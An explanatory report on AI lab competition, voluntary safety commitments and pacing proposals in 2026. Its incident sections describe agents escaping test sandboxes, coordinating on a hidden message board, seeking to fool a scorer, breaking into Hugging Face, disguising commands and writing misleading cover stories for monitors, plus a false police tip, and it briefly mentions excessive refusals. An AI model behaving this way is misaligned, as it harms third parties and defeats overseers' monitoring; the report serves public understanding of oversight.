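Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which ranks Anthropic first. He isn't necessarily contradicting himself, since a company can be the safest of nine and still get a D+ for existential safety. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. That connection is relevant when his organisation singles out Anthropic just before its share sale, but it doesn't make the complaint about the dropped promise less accurate.

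Amodei responded to the substance of the charge in his essay of 30 November, writing that a race to the top is not a contest to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His statement that Anthropic would stop is weaker than the 2023 policy because it depends on what the company's leaders believe, which an auditor can't check. But a company can hold back without having promised to, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model in November.

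### What rivals have managed to do together

Cooperation has worked best when companies had to sacrifice little. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards will often work on another's, so everyone gains from hearing about it early, and no company has to lose customers or delay a release. In the two-lab game, this is closer to a case where caution is the better choice whatever the rival does.

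In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They switched off some of the usual safeguards for these tests and published the results that August. Neither company's models did clearly better overall. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. It also found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects, and that every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic.

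The companies' tests of each other's models were a success. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to report them, and Anthropic published results that favoured its rival. But the models were already on sale, so neither company had to postpone a launch because of what the other found. Postponing a launch would be the difficult part of Musk's proposal for competitors to review each other's models before release.

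Embedded evaluators could fill much of the gap that Wang and colleagues found, because they wouldn't depend on what a company chooses to publish. Amodei wants them to check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. He calls this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable. Anthropic unilaterally committed to this in September and had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. Amodei's example of a suitable organisation is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report.

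OpenAI promised outside evaluation when it signed the White House accord in September, and Amodei describes the accord as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's. But the two companies' promises may turn out quite differently. An evaluator with a desk, a login and access to training records can notice a skipped test that an auditor reading the documents a company hands over may miss.

### When cooperation breaks the law

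Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law since 1890, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output.

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release nothing more capable than their current models for six months. Their customers would wait longer for better products, and each company could keep its prices up without worrying that a rival would soon launch something better. The agreement would look a lot like a cartel, even if the three chief executives made it out of fear.

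A sincere concern for safety probably wouldn't protect companies that agree to limit competition from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. It argued that competition would push engineers into cheap, careless work and endanger the public, which is nearly identical to the race-to-the-bottom argument about AI. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that judges can't excuse an agreement because competition itself is harmful, and that an industry which believes it is must ask Congress for an exemption.

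Plenty of cooperation is lawful. A company can slow down alone and explain why. Competitors can usually share safety findings if they don't discuss prices or release plans, and they can agree on technical standards that don't unfairly exclude anyone. They can also lobby together for a law, even one that would slow them all down, because American courts protect joint appeals to government. Legal trouble starts when companies privately agree on a common limit, and most supporters of pacing want a common limit.

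There are a few possible ways around this. The Justice Department will sometimes tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can also sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and give them a defence against competition lawsuits, as it did for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. That arrangement was meant to get companies to produce and deliver more, so it would be poorly suited to an agreement to produce less. Even if federal officials chose not to sue, states and private plaintiffs could, and a successful private plaintiff can collect three times its losses.

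In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines that explained how they judged collaborations between competitors, which left companies with less official guidance. Congress could remove the problem with a specific antitrust exemption, but had not done so by the end of November 2026. It could also impose the speed limit itself, in which case the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. This may be one reason Amodei's second essay concentrates on legislation.

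### The White House accord

The government brought the competitors together on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title sounds more dramatic than the contents because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign the accord.

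The accord is one page long. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" as a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls". According to Basu, the companies accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. None of the four points is a promise to slow down, though the text leaves room for stricter requirements by referring vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

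Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. They disagree about whether anything more is needed.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee AI policy, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and they agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model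 safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

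According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to monitor whether models are aligned in critical areas and stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They are a sensible response to what went wrong over the summer, and much more focused than the 2023 commitments, which ranged from theft to watermarks to climate change.

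Wang and colleagues recommended that promises be precise and that outsiders be able to verify them. The new dates make the promises more precise, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has an auditor, but they help much less with verification. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five deadlines requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own, so all six could comply while doing very different things. Each company also chooses and presumably pays its auditor, an arrangement that reminded Karpf of Enron.

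The commitments remain voluntary, so a company that ignores the accord faces no fine and loses no licence. But it would annoy a president who has put his name to the deal and strengthen the case for the laws the accord leaves room for. Huang and Sacks don't want those laws, so they have a good reason to hope that everyone complies.

The Federal Trade Commission may be able to punish broken promises more directly. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and for decades it has used this power against businesses that broke their own privacy policies. A developer that advertised its compliance with the accord while skipping the audits might face the same charge. The commission's chairman also helps run the task force that set the deadlines. But the commission can only enforce promises that are clear enough to break, which gives companies an incentive to prefer wording like "will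 aim to", the phrase the White House uses to describe their commitment to hold the board meetings.

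## The incidents of 2026 and how companies responded

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software when hundreds of the agents taking the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also got into real systems during tests. Because customers never saw these tests, the cases are some of the best evidence on whether AI companies detect and correct their own failures.

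### What OpenAI's agents did

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. On 8 July an agent that was stuck found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that used this message board over the next five days, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

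Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them, so they looked for clues about the scorer to help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway. One noted that it should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on after treating another agent's "GO" message, which set a six-minute deadline, as permission. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

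Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but reports no sign of tampering with public models or data. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

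### Who noticed, and when

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet during training. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using to communicate. Security staff rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, but the leaders of that response didn't know the board existed. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

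Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attackers had got any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

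OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but had not applied them to these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well it would catch an unfamiliar kind of failure.

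### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work at its offices for a total of six days. They took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents had together achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not. Some agents had risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

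Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had disguised some commands in roughly 7% of transcripts, though only in small tests. Summarizing the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is only partly reassuring, because a person relying on the same logs would also have been deceived.

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July, which excluded the first warning signs in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. The investigators were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. They could give an independent account of what the agents did, but the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's explanation of why nobody stopped them. This gap is serious because the *New York Times* later reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings.

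### What OpenAI paused

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon resumed a more limited version of this work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, though smaller training runs continued.

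OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the incident and because of early evidence that Astra, its next model, might have hacking abilities the company classes as "critical." It's therefore impossible to say how long the incident alone would have delayed training.

Some of the changes were meant to last. OpenAI now monitors all training and tests that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

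### Anthropic's break-ins and the false police tip

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. It came across them in August while assembling files for METR, and found a fourth case, from January, among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

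At first Anthropic played down what the cases revealed about Claude. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company wrote to Congress that the configuration error best explained the cases and that they were not a sign of "misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. In a later experiment, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and its Mythos 5 model still attacked. The company now calls Claude's actions misaligned. It adds that Claude kept to the exercise it had been given, worked alone and never tried to hide what it had done.

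The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, discovered another set of cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The institute documented 19 such actions, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). Outside testers also make mistakes, as the institute did when it deliberately gave the models internet access, which it no longer does by default.

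On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models on real websites, some of them run by federal, state and local government. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins, but it still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

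In one case, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a false tip about a homicide. The tip was marked as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay unacceptable and said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The mistake didn't require a very capable model. Anthropic had let a model experiment on live websites without making sure that someone would quickly notice what it submitted.

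### What the incidents cost

| Case | Who discovered it | Time until public disclosure | Known cost to the company | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI identified its own agents | 10 days after the breach, 8 weeks after the first warning signs | Investigation, delayed training, more monitoring | Anthropic disclosed similar cases 9 days later |
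| Anthropic's four break-ins | Anthropic, the fourth by chance | About 8 months for the oldest | Searches of transcripts, paused tests | No change known |
| British tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AI Security Institute | Published on 4 August | None known | No change known |
| Claude's false police tip | Anthropic | 83 days | Internet access suspended for internal tests | No change known |

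Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, a small sum for a company of its size. The delays and extra monitoring probably cost much more, but OpenAI imposed those on itself. There is no sign that either company lost many customers. Anthropic's record share sale came only six weeks after its October disclosure.

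Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated its models in early September partly because some customers complained that they refused too much. Those complaints may well have been fair, since a model that refuses legitimate work is a worse product. But they show that customers notice excessive refusals more readily than insufficient caution.

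The incidents led rivals OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also built a tool that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). But Anthropic didn't slow down in response while OpenAI was holding back Astra in August. It concluded that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own risk report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

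### Correction or luck?

Huang and Zuckerberg could fairly cite these responses as support for their view. OpenAI paused training and let in outside investigators without an order from a regulator, and Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts voluntarily. OpenAI identified itself the day after it traced the attack. Huang's rule that a company should stop and fix an unsafe product roughly describes what OpenAI did.

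However, OpenAI was under some pressure to disclose its role. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), so OpenAI could expect someone to trace it eventually. California also required large developers to report some incidents. Anthropic told the police about the tip very late, but that case is a better test of voluntary honesty because the police had no obvious reason to investigate a spam message.

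People who favour restraint can reply that the companies acted only after the harm was done. OpenAI's failure also fits their suspicion that commercial pressure leads companies to protect customers first. OpenAI already had strong safeguards for its public products but hadn't extended them all to its internal tests. When it later gave its models the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. The obvious remedy is to use the same protections in-house, which a company can do without slowing down much, but someone has to insist on it because customers don't see internal tests.

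The restraint camp also attributes the small amount of damage to the models' limited abilities, but at Hugging Face the agents' goals probably mattered at least as much. The agents had administrator-level control of several of the company's clusters but were mostly trying to pass a test. Agents with the same abilities and a more destructive goal could have done much more harm.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

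The argument about limited capabilities has better support in METR's review of whether misalignment in Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July. But this was only their best guess, based mainly on the limits of what the models could do and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

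Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review covered only models that existed in July. If limited abilities are the main reason for thinking those models safe, that reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

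The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, which is to its credit given how critical the review was.

Two weeks later, METR reached a similar conclusion about the danger of AI systems doing AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much more access this time, but could tell the public less about its reasons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Competition can therefore lead a company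 to withhold evidence from the public even when it shares that evidence with evaluators.

### What insiders say

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after the summer's disclosures. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He also wrote that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

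Another researcher, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees were more worried. He said researchers can nudge these systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them, and that companies keep building them because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). This is direct testimony of the race to the bottom from people who would know about the pressure inside their own company.

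In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described internal models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believe their companies can release these models safely. The sources said the models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

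According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models increasingly leave out their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, monitors that read a model's reasoning will become less reliable just as OpenAI is relying on them more in response to the July attack. OpenAI's newer system also inspects a model's internal activity and its actions, which may help.

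OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, citing a recent delay in training. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's first point, since the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. Anthropic made heavy internal use of an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to sell (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026)), so keeping the strongest models in-house would hide more of the risk from customers.

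OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote *An Alien Mind*, is also concerned and has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Mills's sources know things that outsiders don't, but most are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Their descriptions of current tests deserve more weight than their fears about what models might do by the end of the decade, because working at a lab is less of an advantage in forecasting. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are also consistent with those descriptions.

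### Incidents nobody reported

A handful of cases can't show how often companies catch their own failures, because the failures they miss don't appear in the record. Some came to light because Hugging Face noticed an intruder and the British institute was running its own tests. Most of the others are public because Anthropic looked for them and chose to publish, so a company that never searched its transcripts would look safer than Anthropic. Even Anthropic found the January break-in only because it was preparing files for METR.

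The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators on 30 September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst to independent investigation, including of the "motives" behind an agent's behaviour.

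## Delays, pauses and withdrawals: what restraint has done so far

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 followed an attack by its own agents, so it fits even Huang's rule that a company should stop when its product proves unsafe. Supporters of pacing want companies to hold a model back before it has hurt anyone, which is harder. By early December a few companies had done this on their own, and the US government had forced one of them to. Many people had signed appeals for a joint slowdown, but no group of companies had carried one out.

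### Companies acting alone

Zuckerberg cites the delay of Muse, Meta's consumer agent, as evidence that a lab will wait without an order or an agreement. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes his claim that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace. But sales alone gave Meta good reason to wait. An agent is useful only if its users trust it with their accounts, so a security hole in Muse would have hurt the customers Meta most wanted to keep.

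We can tell this kind of delay from one that protects outsiders by asking whether a selfish customer who knew everything the company knows would choose to wait. She would wait for an agent that doesn't leak her email, but not for better misuse classifiers, the programs that block requests that look like attempts to build a weapon or attack a network. A better classifier protects strangers and might refuse one of her own innocent requests.

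Anthropic has delayed models to protect the public. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), it paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, though customers would not have noticed if it hadn't.

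The six-week delay reported on 30 November was a separate decision that concerned training rather than release. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company wants the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. The result of the customer test is mixed here, because any company would guard weights that are very valuable to its competitors, but stolen weights also endanger everyone else.

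Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, though safety and security staff can use it immediately. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Some would be awkward to reverse, though. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

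All this is better evidence for Zuckerberg's view than Muse is. If he is right, companies should sometimes protect outsiders without being asked, and Anthropic did. Investors didn't punish it either. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, since rumours had spread that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. (In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.)

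But Anthropic's founders set the company up to behave this way, so its conduct is weak evidence of what competition would make an ordinary company do. In February it had also dropped its promise to pause, and it could drop the 14-day wait just as easily.

### Appeals for a joint slowdown

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signers wanted labs to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No leading lab announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4.

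The letter gave a lab no way to check whether its rivals had stopped. Anthropic took up that problem in June 2026, when its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* describes their proposal for a system that would let labs verify that competitors around the world had slowed down. Without it, they feared, the "least cautious" developers would catch up, or somebody would use the pause to jump ahead in secret. Anthropic promised to help build such a system but gave no details.

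OpenAI had published a different view the day before, arguing that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI. The two positions are compatible, since a government could order a pause and use Anthropic's system to check it. But both allowed each company to carry on while it waited for someone else to act.

Employees made the next attempt with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that many of OpenAI's staff signed in July. According to Deseret News, it had 1,376 signatures from across the leading labs about a week after publication, and at least a quarter of the signers withheld their names. In the passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signers want government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. That is more modest than the plain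 demand to slow down that the newspaper's columnist read in the letter.

Executives could therefore sign the letter without giving anything up. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders signed it and that the company endorsed it. Still, the letter gave the idea a name, and two months later Amodei used that name for his own plan.

### Orders from Washington

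On 10 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Two days later, a Commerce Department export-control directive barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from using the company's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

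The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. No voluntary measure had taken models that capable away from everyone already using them. But the directive restricted who could use the models, and it apparently left Anthropic's American researchers free to build successors with them.

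OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that the company initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A presidential order issued that June had called for a "voluntary framework" to give officials early access to top models and had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

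Limiting a model's release also does not restrict its use inside the company, such as the test in which GPT-5.6 Sol helped attack Hugging Face.

### Amodei's plan

In his September essay, Amodei defines pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in order. In the first, companies admit embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

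In November Amodei turned this into five principles for a federal law. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and states could pass stricter rules in most areas.

| Principle | What the law would do | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment whenever a company starts training or internally using a new frontier model, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
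| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government or licensed outsiders, and let government block release, training or internal use | Let METR review its risk reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Require roughly employee-like access for outsiders | Works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Speed limit | Require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve later ones | Waits 14 days |
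| Pacing | Slow the growth of capabilities until safety and security catch up | Has delayed training and paused releases |

After June, Anthropic had particular reason to care how a government uses its power to block a model. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

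The speed limit is the most original part, because a compulsory wait would slow every round of recursive self-improvement. The post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests how an auditor might enforce one. The company would file a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. It couldn't swap in a different model, because the hash wouldn't match. The auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific emergency.

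Amodei considers two ways to apply the last principle. A law could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block models above certain capability levels until their safeguards match. He is open to both but prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

### How much time the delays buy

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The median comes from a wide range of simulated outcomes, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

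The figure is so small because Anthropic is delaying one training run but not the research behind it. Its staff can keep running experiments and finding better methods while they wait. This work makes up for most of the lost progress before the run begins, because the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows down. They base this on the AI Futures Project's computer model, which simulates AI speeding up AI research and relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration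 comes from AI.

Waiting periods do better in the same model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, that would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the legal version generous, since the rule would have to start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

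Adding the waits together overstates their effect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. But when Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures model, 14-day waits postponed superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

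These numbers don't deserve much trust down to the day. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a promising research result will be useful in the real world. That change moved the automation of expert work from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of twenty months, which is several times longer than any delay Lifland calculated. The order of the measures is probably more reliable than the length of each delay, because the order follows from how much research each measure interrupts.

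Amodei told investors and readers that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because releasing a product six weeks late may lose Anthropic a good deal of business even if the science slips by only two or three days. For anyone trying to gain time, that is a lot of business to lose for a few days, though the company also gets six more weeks to secure this particular model, which the estimate doesn't include.

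The plan seems too weak by Amodei's own standard. He hopes to gain a year or two, but in the AI Futures model even the 90-day wait gains much less. The rest would have to come from his final principle. Limiting the computing power used for research is the method he likes less, but Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that it could delay the takeoff by a year if, from January 2027, companies limited research on new capabilities to 15% of their computing power. Independent auditors would check how each company divided its computers between customers, safety work and research.

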